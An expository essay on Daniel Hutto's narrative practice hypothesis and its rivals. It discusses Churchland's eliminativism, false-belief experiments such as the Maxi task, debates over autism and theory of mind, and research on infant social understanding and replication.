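# The Narrative Practice Hypothesis and Radical Enactivism's Content-Free Basic Minds

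## Explaining actions by reasons, and the argument that beliefs do not exist

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of making sense of what people do by citing their beliefs, desires and related states. Many philosophers regard it as a theory about unobservable causes of behaviour, and a few have concluded that the theory is probably false and that beliefs and desires do not exist, a position called eliminativism. Daniel Hutto has instead argued since 2004 for the narrative practice hypothesis, which holds that taking part in storytelling is normally how children learn to explain actions. With Erik Myin, he also defends radical enactivism, the view that cognition is fundamentally skilled interaction with the world and does not always involve representing the world as being some way.

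### Beliefs, desires and their contents

A man leaves a party, and a friend explains that he believed the host had insulted him. Hutto, in *The Narrative Practice Hypothesis*, uses this example to show how much such an explanation leaves unsaid. The friend mentions only a belief, but a man who did not mind insults, or who badly wanted to talk to another guest, might have believed the same thing and stayed. The listener has to add that the man wanted to avoid being insulted more than he wanted anything else the party offered. In other cases, the listener has to supply the belief. If the friend predicts that a woman will go to a forest cabin because she wants quiet, the listener assumes she believes the cabin is quiet.

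Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, which are states directed at something a that-clause can state. The man believes that the host insulted him. He might also regret this, or fear that the other guests noticed. The content of a state is how it represents things as being, which can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. His belief has the content that the host insulted him, so it is false if the host was only joking. His desire has the content that he not be insulted. A desire is not true or false, but its content determines which events fulfil or frustrate it.

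A reason-explanation explains an action by the belief and desire for which the person did it. Hutto's strict sense of "folk psychology" requires at least this much, and the contents of the belief and desire must fit together. Suppose the man believed that the host had insulted him and wanted a glass of water. That belief and desire would not yet give him a reason to leave. A full explanation would also cover his character and his history with the host, but Hutto is mainly interested in the minimal pairing of belief and desire and in how people learn to use it.

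### Folk psychology as a theory

A mainstream view in analytic philosophy, called theory theory, is that the listener supplies the missing desire by drawing on folk psychology, which is, or rests on, a theory about unobservable inner causes of behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997, revised 2025) explains that, on this view, we understand minds with the same sort of tool that scientists use on the rest of nature. A belief, like an electron, can't be seen. We infer it from what people do, with the help of general principles, and the word "belief" gets its meaning from its place in those principles.

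Theory theorists differ over where the theory comes from. Some place it in a specialised mental module, which may be innate. Others, such as the psychologist Alison Gopnik, think each child builds and revises it by collecting evidence, much as a scientist would. According to the main rival, simulation theory, we understand other people by using our own minds as models of theirs, feeding in pretend beliefs and desires and seeing what results.

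The philosopher Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, wrote some of the principles out. A simple one is that anyone who fears that p desires that not-p, whatever proposition p may be. The principle closest to reason-explanation runs roughly as follows, where x is any person:

*If x desires that p, believes that if q then p, and is able to bring it about that q, then, barring conflicting desires or preferred strategies, x brings it about that q.*

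In the party case, p is that the man suffers no more insults and q is that he leaves. The friend's explanation is more compressed than it first seemed, because the principle requires a belief that leaving will end the insults, and the friend mentioned only a belief that there had been an insult.

Churchland's main evidence that these principles form a theory is their likeness to the laws of physics. The law that a body of mass m under a net force f accelerates at f/m covers all numbers m and f and uses an arithmetical relation between them. Similarly, the folk-psychological principle covers all propositions p and q and uses a logical relation between them. Churchland thinks the parallel is perfect, apart from the exchange of numbers for propositions. It shows that a philosopher can write folk psychology down as a theory, but it doesn't settle whether ordinary people rely on such a theory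 when they explain why someone left a party. A linguist can also write down rules for a language whose speakers never learned it as a set of rules.

### Churchland's argument

If folk psychology is a theory, it can turn out to be a bad one. Churchland's argument goes like this:

1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory, and beliefs and desires are among the things it posits.
2. It explains little of mental life, it has stagnated for more than two thousand years, and it fits badly with the other sciences.
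3. Better theories replace theories like that, and people stop believing in the things that the old theories posited.
4. Beliefs and desires are therefore serious candidates for elimination.

The narrative practice hypothesis denies step 1. If explaining actions by reasons is a practice that children learn through stories, it is not obvious that evidence could refute it.

The conclusion is more cautious than the label "eliminativism" suggests. Churchland says that the facts support nothing stronger "at this stage". The philosopher William G. Lycan defines eliminativism about propositional attitudes as materialism plus the claim that no creature has ever had a belief, desire, intention, hope or wish. He adds that nobody accepts this without qualification. Supporters have endorsed it as a plausible conjecture or a good bet.

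Most of Churchland's evidence supports step 2. Folk psychology explains almost nothing about mental illness, sleep, memory, differences in intelligence, or how a fielder catches a ball on the run. It explains learning especially poorly. If learning consists in storing and manipulating propositional attitudes, we still need to explain how a creature learns to do that, and infants and animals learn a great deal without any language. Churchland also claims that folk psychology has stagnated, and that we explain one another hardly any better than Sophocles did. The only large change is that its scope has shrunk, since people once also explained the wind and the sea by attributing moods to them. Meanwhile, physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience have grown together into one account of the human animal, and beliefs have no place in it so far. Churchland compares folk psychology's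 position to that of alchemy when chemistry was taking shape.

Some of these charges are stronger than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* reports that defenders of folk psychology reply that a theory can be incomplete without being radically false, and that folk psychology has stimulated fruitful research in scientific psychology. The point about incompleteness seems right, since failing to explain sleep does not weaken the explanation of why the man left the party. The charge of stagnation depends on step 1, because the fact that Sophocles would recognise our way of giving reasons is a failure only if we give reasons in order to make better and better predictions. The problem about learning is harder to dismiss, because it concerns creatures who have minds but do not yet have sentences.

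Step 3 depends on an unstated choice between two kinds of theory change, which the philosopher Steven Savitt distinguished in 1974 as conservative and radical. When physicists identified light with electromagnetic radiation, they corrected many older ideas about light, but nobody concluded that light did not exist. This was a conservative change. The change was radical in the case of demons, which were dropped because nothing in modern accounts of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome resembles a malevolent spirit closely enough to deserve the name. Churchland's argument requires beliefs to be rejected as demons were, but he concedes that a successful reduction, which would treat beliefs like light, remains possible.

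A popular objection is that eliminativism refutes itself. To assert it is to express a belief, so if there are no beliefs, the assertion is meaningless noise. Paul Churchland replies with a parallel he takes from Patricia Churchland. A seventeenth-century philosopher might argue that anyone who denies that vital spirit exists must lack it, and must therefore be dead and unable to assert anything. This argument assumes the theory of life that is in dispute, just as the objection to eliminativism assumes that meaning depends on belief. The reply is fair, but the eliminativist still needs some other account of what an assertion is.

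Denying step 1 may not defeat the argument either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on eliminativism points out that the eliminativist can use a weaker premise, that we have concepts of mental states and that these concepts assign certain properties to states we take to be real. Someone who learned the concept of belief from fairy tales could still be using a concept that fits nothing. So the narrative account has to explain both how people learn to say that someone believed something and what they commit themselves to when they say it.

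### Maxi and the chocolate

Psychologists have their own reasons for talking of a "theory of mind", many of which go back to a 1983 experiment by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. They told children a story about a boy called Maxi, who puts his chocolate in a cupboard and leaves the room. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a different cupboard. The experimenter then asks where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. The child knows where the chocolate is, but to answer correctly must set that knowledge aside and point to the cupboard where Maxi left it. A test that asks what a character with a mistaken belief will think or do is called a false-belief task.

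Wimmer and Perner tested children from three to nine with two such stories. Their abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reprints in an online catalogue of proposed evolved traits, gives the share who pointed to the right place both times:

| Age | Correct in both stories |
|---|---|
| 3–4 years | 0% |
| 4–6 years | 57% |
| 6–9 years | 86% |

Forgetting does not explain most of the mistakes made by children aged four to six, since they had forgotten the first location in only about a fifth of those cases.

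Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies and found that preschoolers move from below chance to above it, across different countries and versions of the task. Three-year-olds score below chance because they tend to say that Maxi will look where the chocolate really is, instead of guessing. Psychologists usually take passing to show that a child understands beliefs as representations, which can differ from the facts and guide what people do. Baron-Cohen (1985), writing with Alan Leslie and Uta Frith, called the Maxi study a convincing demonstration that normal four-year-olds are capable of an explicit theory of mind. Wellman and colleagues read the pattern as a change in children's concepts, and as evidence against the idea that confusing tasks hide an understanding that younger children already have.

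Both failing and passing a false-belief task can be interpreted in other ways. Bloom and German (2000) observe that the task is hard even for a child who knows that beliefs can be false, since the child must follow two characters through a narrative and remember where the chocolate was as well as where it is. A child may also pass without understanding false beliefs. Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues, who note that researchers have relied on false-belief tasks as the gold standard for 35 years, added a third hiding place. Neuroscience News' *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs* reports that young children, asked where Maxi would look, divided their answers equally between the box where he had left the chocolate and a box that had never held it. A child who reasons only that Maxi will get it wrong because he did not see the move would answer the usual version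 correctly, since it has only one wrong box, but would have to choose between two wrong boxes in this one.

Researchers also disagree about age. Sodian, Kaltefleiter and Schuwerk (2024) describe a standard view that marked development occurs between the ages of two and a half and four. Studies of infants and toddlers have challenged this view for twenty years.

Hutto argues that even if passing a false-belief task shows a grasp of belief, it does not show a grasp of reasons. A child may know that someone likes yoghurt and that people can be mistaken, without understanding that someone eats yoghurt for breakfast because she believes it is healthy and wants to be healthy. The original experiment is some evidence against this. Wimmer and Perner told the children that Maxi wanted either to deceive a rival or to help a friend. Children who had correctly predicted where he would search also worked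 out, 85% of the time, that he would send the friend to the cupboard where he had left the chocolate and the rival to the other one, where it actually was. These children were combining a false belief with an aim, but the experimenters had supplied the aim and did not ask them to find a reason for something Maxi had already done. Later work favours Hutto. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on folk psychology, Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill reported in 2009 that older children who pass false-belief tasks still have trouble with the way beliefs interact with desires.

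### Learning to give reasons, and having content

How people learn to explain actions by reasons is a question about a skill, and the evidence for it comes from what children hear, say and can explain at a given age. A separate question is whether minds without language have contentful states, which represent the world as being some way and so could be false. This question covers infants, animals and the parts of adult mental life that do not depend on words. A philosopher could agree with Hutto that children learn to give reasons through stories and still think that their brains had content from birth, while another could deny that infants have contentful states and still think that older children learn to explain actions by acquiring a theory.

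Hutto combines the story-based account of learning with the claim, developed with Myin, that basic minds lack content. This combination would support eliminativism only if beliefs had to be contentful brain states, as many theory theorists suppose. In that case, if nothing in the brain had content, there would be no beliefs. But if having beliefs depends instead on having joined a community that talks and gives reasons, the man at the party could believe that the host had insulted him without any state of his brain having that content.

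## What Little Red Riding Hood teaches a child

Most five-year-olds can say that Maxi thinks his chocolate is still in the first cupboard. The narrative practice hypothesis concerns what they must still learn to explain why someone acted. In *Folk Psychological Narratives* (2008), Hutto's core claim is that children learn the basic structure of folk psychology, and when and how to use it, through direct encounters with stories about people who act for reasons. Responsive caregivers normally tell these stories and discuss them with the child. Hutto calls this the normal route, which allows for others.

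### What a child needs before giving reasons

Hutto lists four requirements for being a folk psychologist:

1. a practical understanding of propositional attitudes such as belief and desire;
2. the ability to represent their contents;
3. an understanding of how the attitudes combine with one another, and with perception and emotion;
4. the ability to apply all of this sensitively, allowing for the person's character, circumstances and so on.

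The hypothesis explains only the third and fourth. Hutto assumes that children already have a basic grasp of belief and desire, which they acquire in stages as their language grows. At that point they don't yet know how to put the two together, like a cook who has the ingredients for a cake but no recipe.

In the yoghurt example, a girl of about two can understand that her brother wants yoghurt and predict that he will reach for it. Later she can also attribute beliefs to him, perhaps by assuming that people believe what they sincerely say. If he says that yoghurt is healthy, she concludes that he believes it. But until she connects that belief with a desire to be healthy, she can't distinguish wanting yoghurt for this reason from wanting it for the taste.

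Hutto cites the psychologists Jeremy Carpendale and Charlie Lewis, who reported in 2004 that five-year-olds fail when they have to use a simple understanding of false belief to draw further inferences about people's perspectives. This supports the view that children understand belief before they can apply that understanding, but it doesn't show that stories teach them to apply it, since memory and reasoning also improve at that age.

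### The pattern that remains

Hutto's main example is a short version of "Little Red Riding Hood". A woodcutter tells the girl that her grandmother is ill. The girl wants to make her feel better and thinks a basket of treats will help, so she carries one through the woods. At the house, she falsely believes that the wolf in the bed is her grandmother. When she realises it is a wolf, she is frightened and runs away, because she knows wolves can hurt people. The wolf, who wants to eat her, leaps out of bed and chases her.

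Hutto suggests replacing the mental verbs with neutral symbols. If ▲ replaces "wants" and ● replaces "thinks", the sentence about the basket becomes:

*She ▲ to make her grandmother feel better, and she ● that a basket of treats will help, so she brings a basket.*

If G stands for the grandmother's feeling better and A for bringing the basket, the story follows a general pattern: *x* ▲ G, *x* ● that A brings about G, so *x* does A. In ordinary words, Little Red Riding Hood wants G, thinks A brings about G, and so does A. A child could reuse the pattern for a boy who wants a biscuit and thinks standing on a chair will get him one.

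The other actions in the tale fit the pattern less completely. If ● also stands for "realises" and "knows", the three main actions look like this:

| Action | ▲ | ● |
|---|---|---|
| The girl takes the basket | to make her grandmother feel better | that treats will help |
| The girl runs away | the listener must supply this: not to be hurt | that this is a wolf, and that wolves can hurt people |
| The wolf chases her | to eat her | the listener must supply this: that chasing her will let him catch her |

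The tale gives both the belief and the desire behind only the first action. A child who has grasped how they fit together there could use that pattern to complete the reasons for the other two, much as the listener did with the man who left the party. The tale also shows that characters act on what they believe, even when the belief is false. The girl approaches the bed because she thinks her grandmother is in it, and the child listening knows she is wrong.

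The pattern is nearly the same as the principle that Churchland stated as part of a theory. Hutto accepts that folk psychology has this structure, but denies that children must construct a theory to learn it. The examples already contain what the child has to learn, and he thinks that even simple pattern-learning networks could extract it. He gives the same answer to the argument that folk psychology must be largely innate because children hear too little to learn it from. The philosopher Alvin Goldman doubted that many children have mothers who recite its principles to them. Hutto replies that children don't need this if they hear many stories that follow those principles.

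The neutral symbols also show that a child could master the story's pattern without knowing that ▲ means wanting and ● means thinking. The story doesn't teach that knowledge, which belongs to the first requirement and which the hypothesis presupposes. Someone who thinks that a theory supplies the concepts of belief and desire could therefore accept the whole analysis of the fairy tale.

A 2010 review of *Folk Psychological Narratives* in *Grazer Philosophische Studien* asks why a framework of rules about how attitudes interact shouldn't count as a theory. Hutto answers that cricket and chess have rules too, but those rules rest on convention. The comparison works for learning, since nobody discovers how a bishop moves by testing hypotheses, but it works less well for whether an explanation is true. "She went because she thought the treats would help" seems to describe what actually moved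 her, and it could be wrong even if everyone in the community would accept it as a good reason.

### Character and circumstance

In *Folk Psychological Narratives and the Case of Autism* (2003), Hutto imagines explaining that he swallowed an acorn because he believed it was an acorn and wanted to eat acorns. The belief and desire fit together, but the listener is as puzzled as before. To make sense of the act, he would have to say enough about himself or his situation for the listener to see why anyone would want to eat an acorn.

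The fairy tale supplies this kind of background. In the version Hutto quotes, the girl is described in brackets as a nice, caring child, and the woodcutter has just told her that her grandmother is sick. A selfish girl might have had the same belief about the treats and stayed at home. A more suspicious girl might have looked at the figure in the bed and formed a different belief. By comparing characters and following one character as the plot changes, children learn which details matter to an explanation and roughly how to adjust for them. This is the fourth requirement, and Hutto thinks his rivals neglect it.

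Theory theorists usually deal with such details by adding an "all else being equal" clause to their principles. Churchland's version, for example, sets aside conflicting desires and preferred strategies. Hutto objects that much of the everyday skill is recognising when all else is *not* equal. A theory theorist could reply that every science separates its laws from the skill of applying them, and that a physicist who can't mend a bicycle still has a theory of forces. But this leaves the skill unexplained, while Hutto at least proposes where children learn it. He admits that fairy-tale characters are simple and that early stories teach only the basics. A mature understanding of reasons, he says, takes richer material, including adult conversation and serious novels.

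### The story and the telling

"Narrative" can mean a story or the act of telling it. "Little Red Riding Hood," which has versions by Perrault and the Brothers Grimm, is a story, and so are a piece of gossip and a father's account of why he came home late. The telling is an exchange between people, and Hutto considers it essential to the child's learning.

An adult reading to a child rarely keeps to the text. The adult does the wolf's voice, explains how the girl feels, hints at motives that the book leaves out, and asks questions such as "Why do you think she did that?" The child has to explain, and the adult can correct the explanation. If the child says that the girl went into the woods because the wolf was in grandmother's bed, the adult can point out that the girl didn't know that yet. The child learns from the correction that a fact can't be a character's reason for acting unless she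 knows it.

According to Hutto, these conversations build on what children can already do. Children's first picture books show objects, emotions and actions without reasons, and characters with complicated attitudes come in only gradually. Storytelling of the right kind is usually well under way by three or four. Children also respond to the characters emotionally and imagine being in their place. A separate difficulty, which the *Grazer* review also raises, is whether children could follow a story about reasons without already understanding reasons.

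### Asking the person who acted

Hutto thinks that adults need reason-explanations less often than philosophers suppose. Most encounters follow familiar roles and rules, so nobody asks why a bus driver stops at a bus stop. People want an explanation when somebody does something unexpected, which is also when an onlooker is most likely to guess wrong. The best way to find out is to ask, because the person who acted can tailor the explanation to whatever puzzles the listener. Hutto therefore regards hearing such explanations as the main use of folk psychology and guessing at someone's reasons from the outside as a secondary one.

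His 2008 book illustrates this with a domestic mishap, which OnFiction's *Folk Psychology and Narrative* (2009) retells. Before a trip abroad, Hutto asked his wife to book his car into their local garage and gave her the phone number. On the morning of his flight they set out in separate cars, and she drove in front with his luggage. When she drove past the turning for the garage, he flashed his lights. He was short of time and couldn't make sense of what she was doing, although he knew her and the situation well. She had thought the number was for their old garage, in the next village, and was driving there.

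Hutto concludes that neither theory nor simulation could reliably have produced this explanation. That is true, but it weakens theory theory less than he suggests. A doctor with an excellent theory of disease may still need a blood test, and Hutto, in the car, lacked a fact about a phone number. His wife's explanation made sense to him at once because he could fit her mistaken belief to her desire to help. A theory theorist can say that Hutto used the theory to understand her answer. The anecdote is better evidence about how we usually find out someone's reasons than about what enables us to understand them.

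People can also lie about their reasons or misjudge them, and Hutto concedes that asking is not foolproof. A listener who doubts an account has to judge why the speaker really acted, so outside speculation can't be entirely secondary to asking.

Hutto also gives first-hand accounts priority in explaining how the practice began, using a fable adapted from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. In Sellars's version, a genius called Jones lives among people who can describe only outward behaviour, and he invents the idea of inner thoughts by modelling them on speech. Hutto's Jones is mainly a good listener. His companions already explain their plans aloud, and he picks up the idea of acting for a reason from their accounts. Hutto offers this as a myth and doesn't claim to know exactly how it happened. The fable shows that people could have had the idea of a reason without first theorising about one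 another, as long as they could already plan and talk in complex sentences.

### Rules learned by heart

Hutto allows that someone could do without stories by memorising the principles of folk psychology, with rules for applying them, and working out other people's reasons step by step. He thinks the result would be inferior, because the person would know how beliefs and desires relate but lack an easy sense of when to attribute them. As an example, he writes that some autistic people eventually pass false-belief tasks by calculating in this way but remain awkward with others. He cites Temple Grandin, an autistic woman who devised rules for understanding people and still compared herself to an anthropologist on Mars.

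Four years earlier Hutto went further and claimed that autistic people do not recognise that others have perspectives at all. He relied partly on experiments in which autistic participants could put cartoon frames in order when the story was about mechanical events or simple behaviour, but had trouble when it depended on the characters' beliefs. He also suggested that non-autistic children come to recognise perspectives through conversation, in which people constantly have to correct their idea of how the other person sees things.

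Recent critics reject much of the research behind this picture. *The theory of mind hypothesis of autism*, from the Centre for Research in Autism and Education, summarises a 2025 review by Long, Catmur and Bird. They argue that no existing version of the hypothesis fully explains autism, and that the evidence contradicts the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind. Some tests mix recognising emotions with working out what someone thinks, so alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying emotions, may explain the differences between autistic and non-autistic groups. Other tests have no clearly correct answer.

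In *Autistic people are not mind blind* (2026), the philosopher Travis LaCroix points out that one in five autistic children passed the false-belief task in the 1985 study by Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith. In later studies, vocabulary often predicted performance better than an autism diagnosis did. In *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind* (2026), LaCroix rejects even the weaker claim that autistic people often have difficulty with theory of mind, arguing that researchers have kept adjusting the hypothesis to protect it from contrary results.

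Baron-Cohen, Leslie, Frith and thirteen co-authors disagree. In *Do autistic people have degrees of disability in 'theory of mind'?*, they reply that many meta-analyses, covering more than forty years of research, have produced consistent results. They conclude that autistic people have, on average, degrees of disability in theory of mind compared with the general population.

Even if they are right about the average, this would not support Hutto's 2003 claim, which allowed for no degrees. Neither result on the task could count against his 2007 version, because he takes failing as a sign that someone lacks the normal understanding and passing as a sign that the person has calculated the answer. The remaining evidence is social awkwardness, but both people in an interaction can contribute to that. As LaCroix reports, non-autistic people are just as poor at interpreting autistic people's expressions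 as autistic people are at interpreting theirs.

Hutto's general account might explain this better than his remarks on autism do. Long, Catmur and Bird propose that understanding a mind requires knowing how minds vary, for instance in how trusting or reckless people are, or how well they remember. That is close to Hutto's fourth requirement. If stories teach people which differences to allow for, people who hear mostly stories about non-autistic characters should be poor at understanding autistic people.

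Autism doesn't rule out the storytelling route either. *Intensive exposure to narrative in story books as a possibly effective treatment* describes eight Japanese storybooks written for parents to share with their autistic children, pausing to ask about the characters' minds. In one, a boy called Taichi shows a frog to a girl in his class, who screams and cries, and the teacher tells him off. On his way to release the frog, he meets another girl, who asks what he is holding. The parent then asks the child why this embarrasses Taichi. To answer, the child has to connect Taichi's feelings with what happened at school, which is the kind of practice Hutto thinks other children get from bedtime stories. In any case, people don't have to be autistic to learn folk psychology by rote, since anyone could memorise Churchland's principles.

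### Tollefsen's objections

The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen, reviewing *Folk Psychological Narratives*, looked through her shelf of children's books and found that they hardly ever state characters' reasons for acting. The Curious George books describe George as curious and sometimes as scared. They don't explain that he went to the pizza place because someone had asked him to fetch a pizza. In her view, children's stories tell what characters do and leave the reasons implicit. One shelf is a small sample, but researchers have counted mental-state words in many more books.

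In *Limited engagements and narrative extensions* (2008), Hutto addressed a similar objection from the philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe. He could answer that adults supply the missing reasons as they read, and that children also hear reasons in ordinary conversation. But that answer makes the Red Riding Hood passage less useful as evidence. Hutto took the passage from an academic article by the psychologist Angeline Lillard, whose summary of the story states what the characters think and want. A child who hears a version closer to Curious George has to get "she thinks" and "she wants" from somewhere else.

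Tollefsen suspects that this source is the caregiver. If the adult asks why George did something and corrects the child's answer, the adult is teaching the child about reasons, and the book only provides an occasion for it. Hutto can accept most of this, because responsive caregivers were part of his hypothesis from the start. He can add that a story gives them something to discuss in which the relevant circumstances are visible, whereas real people's reasons are often hidden. But accepting Tollefsen's point makes the hypothesis less distinctive. If talking about why a cousin slammed the door works equally well, then talk about reasons matters whether or not it involves anything most people would call a story.

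It also matters whether most children get this kind of attention. Hutto admitted that he had no precise figures on how many such stories children hear, but thought that most cultures provide enough. Tollefsen doubts it, citing American data on literacy and reading at home and the hours many children spend passively watching television. The *Grazer* review suggests testing whether children who engage with stories less also understand reasons less well, as they should if stories are as important as Hutto says. Such a finding would not be enough on its own, because theory theorists can agree that stories help. Hutto needs evidence that children don't also require an innate or self-constructed theory.

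Tollefsen's remaining objection is that Hutto may be explaining a different ability from the one psychologists call innate. Psychologists who say that theory of mind is innate often mean the ability to understand and attribute beliefs and desires. They could agree that culture teaches children to tell rich stories about people's reasons, and still hold that the underlying concepts are innate. Hutto replied in 2008 that his hypothesis competes directly with theory theory and simulation theory insofar as they claim to explain the core structure of our ability to understand reasons. This is a good answer to Churchland, since the principle linking desire, belief and action is a central part of the supposed theory. But Tollefsen is right that Hutto may disagree little with a psychologist who claims only that the concept of belief is innate.

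## Infants and caregivers: social understanding before stories

Psychologists who think the concept of belief is innate look for signs of it in babies, who can't talk yet and haven't followed any stories. Hutto agrees that babies understand other people but denies that they do so by attributing beliefs to them. He draws on the philosopher Shaun Gallagher's interaction theory, which holds that we understand people mostly by perceiving and responding to them, and only occasionally by working out what is in their minds.

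### From faces to objects to stories

In *Understanding others through Primary Interaction and Narrative Practice* (2008), Gallagher and Hutto describe three abilities that develop one after another. The earlier ones remain after the later ones develop, so adults still use them whenever they talk face to face.

The earliest ability, which the psychologist Colwyn Trevarthen called primary intersubjectivity, is responding to another person's face, voice and movements, as when a baby coos and waves in time with her mother's speech. At five to seven months, babies notice whether a face and a voice express the same emotion. At ten or eleven months, they can divide someone's continuous behaviour at the points where one intention ends and the next begins. Gallagher and Hutto conclude that a baby can tell what people feel, whether they are attending to her and whether they are friendly, long before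 she can wonder what they believe.

Secondary intersubjectivity, also Trevarthen's term, begins at around one year, when babies' interactions with other people come to include objects. At 9 to 14 months, babies start to share attention with adults, looking back and forth between an adult's eyes and a toy to check that they are both looking at it. They learn what things are for by seeing what people do with them, and they use the setting to understand people's movements. A child can see that her father wants the food he is reaching for, or that he means to open the door.

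Narrative competence comes last and develops through the kind of storytelling Hutto describes. He also uses the two earlier abilities to explain how children can follow their first stories.

Gallagher and Hutto argue that theory theory and simulation theory misdescribe everyday encounters. If we consciously theorised about other people or imagined ourselves in their place, we would notice, and we rarely do, except when someone's behaviour is puzzling. Some simulation theorists reply that the simulation is unconscious, and point to mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when we act and when we see someone else act. Gallagher and Hutto answer that simulating someone means pretending to be in that person's position, and neurons can't pretend. This is a good objection to calling these cells' activity simulation. It is a weaker objection to theory theory, which requires only that the brain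 draw inferences, though Gallagher and Hutto say there is no evidence of unconscious theorising either.

### Babies who expect an answer

Some of the best evidence for primary intersubjectivity comes from experiments in which an adult stops responding. In 1978, Edward Tronick and his colleagues filmed seven mothers with babies aged one to four months. Each mother played normally with her baby and, at another time, faced the baby with a still, blank expression. The babies tried to get a reaction, then turned away and became withdrawn. Many researchers have since repeated this "still-face" procedure, and babies generally smile less, look away more and become more upset.

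A motionless face is strange in itself, so the babies may simply have disliked the sight of it. Lynne Murray and Trevarthen addressed this in 1985 by putting mothers and their six- to twelve-week-old babies in separate rooms, connected by live video. They then showed each baby a recording of the mother from earlier in the session. She smiled and spoke just as warmly, but no longer in response to what the baby was doing. The babies looked at her less and became distressed.

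Murray and Trevarthen tested only a few babies, and in 1998 Philippe Rochat and his colleagues found no such difference in two-month-olds. A year later, Jacqueline Nadel's team did find it, in ten babies of about nine weeks. The team showed the babies live video before and after the recording, so tiredness alone could not explain the change.

These results fit the view that children come to understand beliefs late, because a baby can notice that her mother has stopped responding without thinking about her mother's thoughts. But the results don't show that the baby understands her mother as a person with feelings, because babies also enjoy making a mobile move by kicking and may protest when it stops.

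Gallagher and Hutto trace this social understanding back to birth, based on newborn imitation. In 1977, Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies aged 12 to 21 days copied an adult who stuck out his tongue, opened his mouth, pushed out his lips or moved his fingers. In 1983, they reported that 40 newborns less than three days old copied tongue and mouth movements. A newborn has never seen her own face, so to copy a tongue movement she would have to match what she sees to what she feels. Gallagher and Hutto infer that she responds to the adult as a being like herself.

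Janine Oostenbroek and her colleagues cast doubt on newborn imitation in 2016. They tested 106 babies at one, three, six and nine weeks, and compared their responses to eleven displays, which included objects as well as human gestures. The babies did not reliably copy any of the gestures. They stuck out their tongues when an adult did, but about as often in response to some of the other displays. Earlier experimenters, who usually compared only two or three gestures, could have mistaken general excitement for copying. Meltzoff and twelve colleagues replied that the study had serious design flaws, and that the same data, properly analysed, showed imitation of tongue movements. Oostenbroek's team rejected the reanalysis.

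In 2021, Jacqueline Davis and her colleagues, including Oostenbroek, combined 336 results from experiments on newborn imitation. They found imitation on average, but its apparent strength depended on which researchers ran the experiments. Newborn imitation is therefore a poor foundation for interaction theory. The theory doesn't need it, because in their first weeks of contact with caregivers babies could acquire the abilities that the video experiments measured. Imitation also wouldn't decide between interaction theory and its rivals, since Meltzoff himself shares Gopnik's version of theory theory.

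### Seeing anger and inferring it

Interaction theorists claim that we can often directly perceive what people feel or intend. When someone scowls and slams down a cup, we see the anger rather than infer it from their movements. Gallagher (2008), in *Understanding Others*, complains that even researchers who study interaction tend to picture two minds trying to communicate across a gap. People sometimes hide their feelings, but Gallagher and Hutto, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, note that this doesn't mean feelings are always hidden.

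One objection is that perception may depend on inferences we don't notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on folk psychology describes a version of theory theory that builds on predictive processing, the view that the brain perceives things by guessing at the causes of its sensory signals and correcting its guesses when they fail. If that is how we see a cup, we could see anger in the same way, by inferring a state of mind from a face. Seeing anger would still feel immediate, as seeing a cup does, so the feeling of immediacy would not rule out inference.

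The philosopher Marc Slors warns against attributing features of a scientist's model to the brain itself. Astronomers, for example, can calculate a planet's path without supposing that the planet calculates it. Whether brain processes are literally inferences also depends on whether they have content, and Hutto denies that they do in basic minds.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a person can see anger directly even if her brain does a lot of work to make this possible. The disagreement matters when the supposed inference uses the concept of belief, and here Gallagher and Hutto overreach. They write that what we might call a person's belief or desire "is expressed directly in their actions and behaviors", which is plausible for a child's desire for a biscuit she is reaching for. But Hutto watched his wife drive past the turning for the garage and couldn't see what she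 believed. Similarly, an onlooker who wants to know where Maxi will search has to keep track of what Maxi has and hasn't seen, because his face won't reveal it.

### Do infants track false beliefs?

In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds keep track of other people's false beliefs. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* summarises their experiment. Infants watched an actor leave a toy in one place, and the toy then moved while she was away. When she came back, they looked longer if she searched the new location than if she searched the original one. Onishi and Baillargeon took the longer looking as surprise, which suggests that the infants expected her to act on her false belief. In 2007, other teams reported similar abilities at 13 and 25 months.

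If this interpretation is right, it is a serious problem for Hutto. He assumes that children come to understand belief in stages, as their language grows, and these infants could barely talk. They would also have to combine the actor's belief about the toy with her desire to get it, which is close to the pairing he thinks children learn from stories. He could still say that the infants can't explain actions or take someone's character into account, but his hypothesis would have much less to explain.

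Later researchers have had trouble repeating some of these findings. In the 2007 study with 25-month-olds, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra recorded where toddlers looked just before an actor reached for a ball. A puppet had removed the ball while the actor's back was turned, and 17 of the 20 toddlers looked first towards the place where she should have expected it to be. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to reproduce the effect in 48 two- to three-year-olds and, in a second attempt, in 78 toddlers aged 25 months.

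Two of the original authors then took part in another replication attempt. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 toddlers, using the original materials as far as possible. Only about half looked to the correct place even when they didn't need to consider a false belief. This undermines the original evidence, but it doesn't show that toddlers fail to understand belief. If they don't reliably look ahead in this simpler case, the method can't show what they expect when someone has a false belief.

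ManyBabies 2, a collaboration between laboratories around the world, set out to fix this problem. Its members include Baillargeon, Southgate and several researchers who had failed to replicate the early findings. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the collaboration's first main experiment, with 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. The experiment tested whether people watching a scene distinguish a character who knows where something is from one who doesn't. Many psychologists think children learn to make this distinction before they understand false belief, which the experiment did not test.

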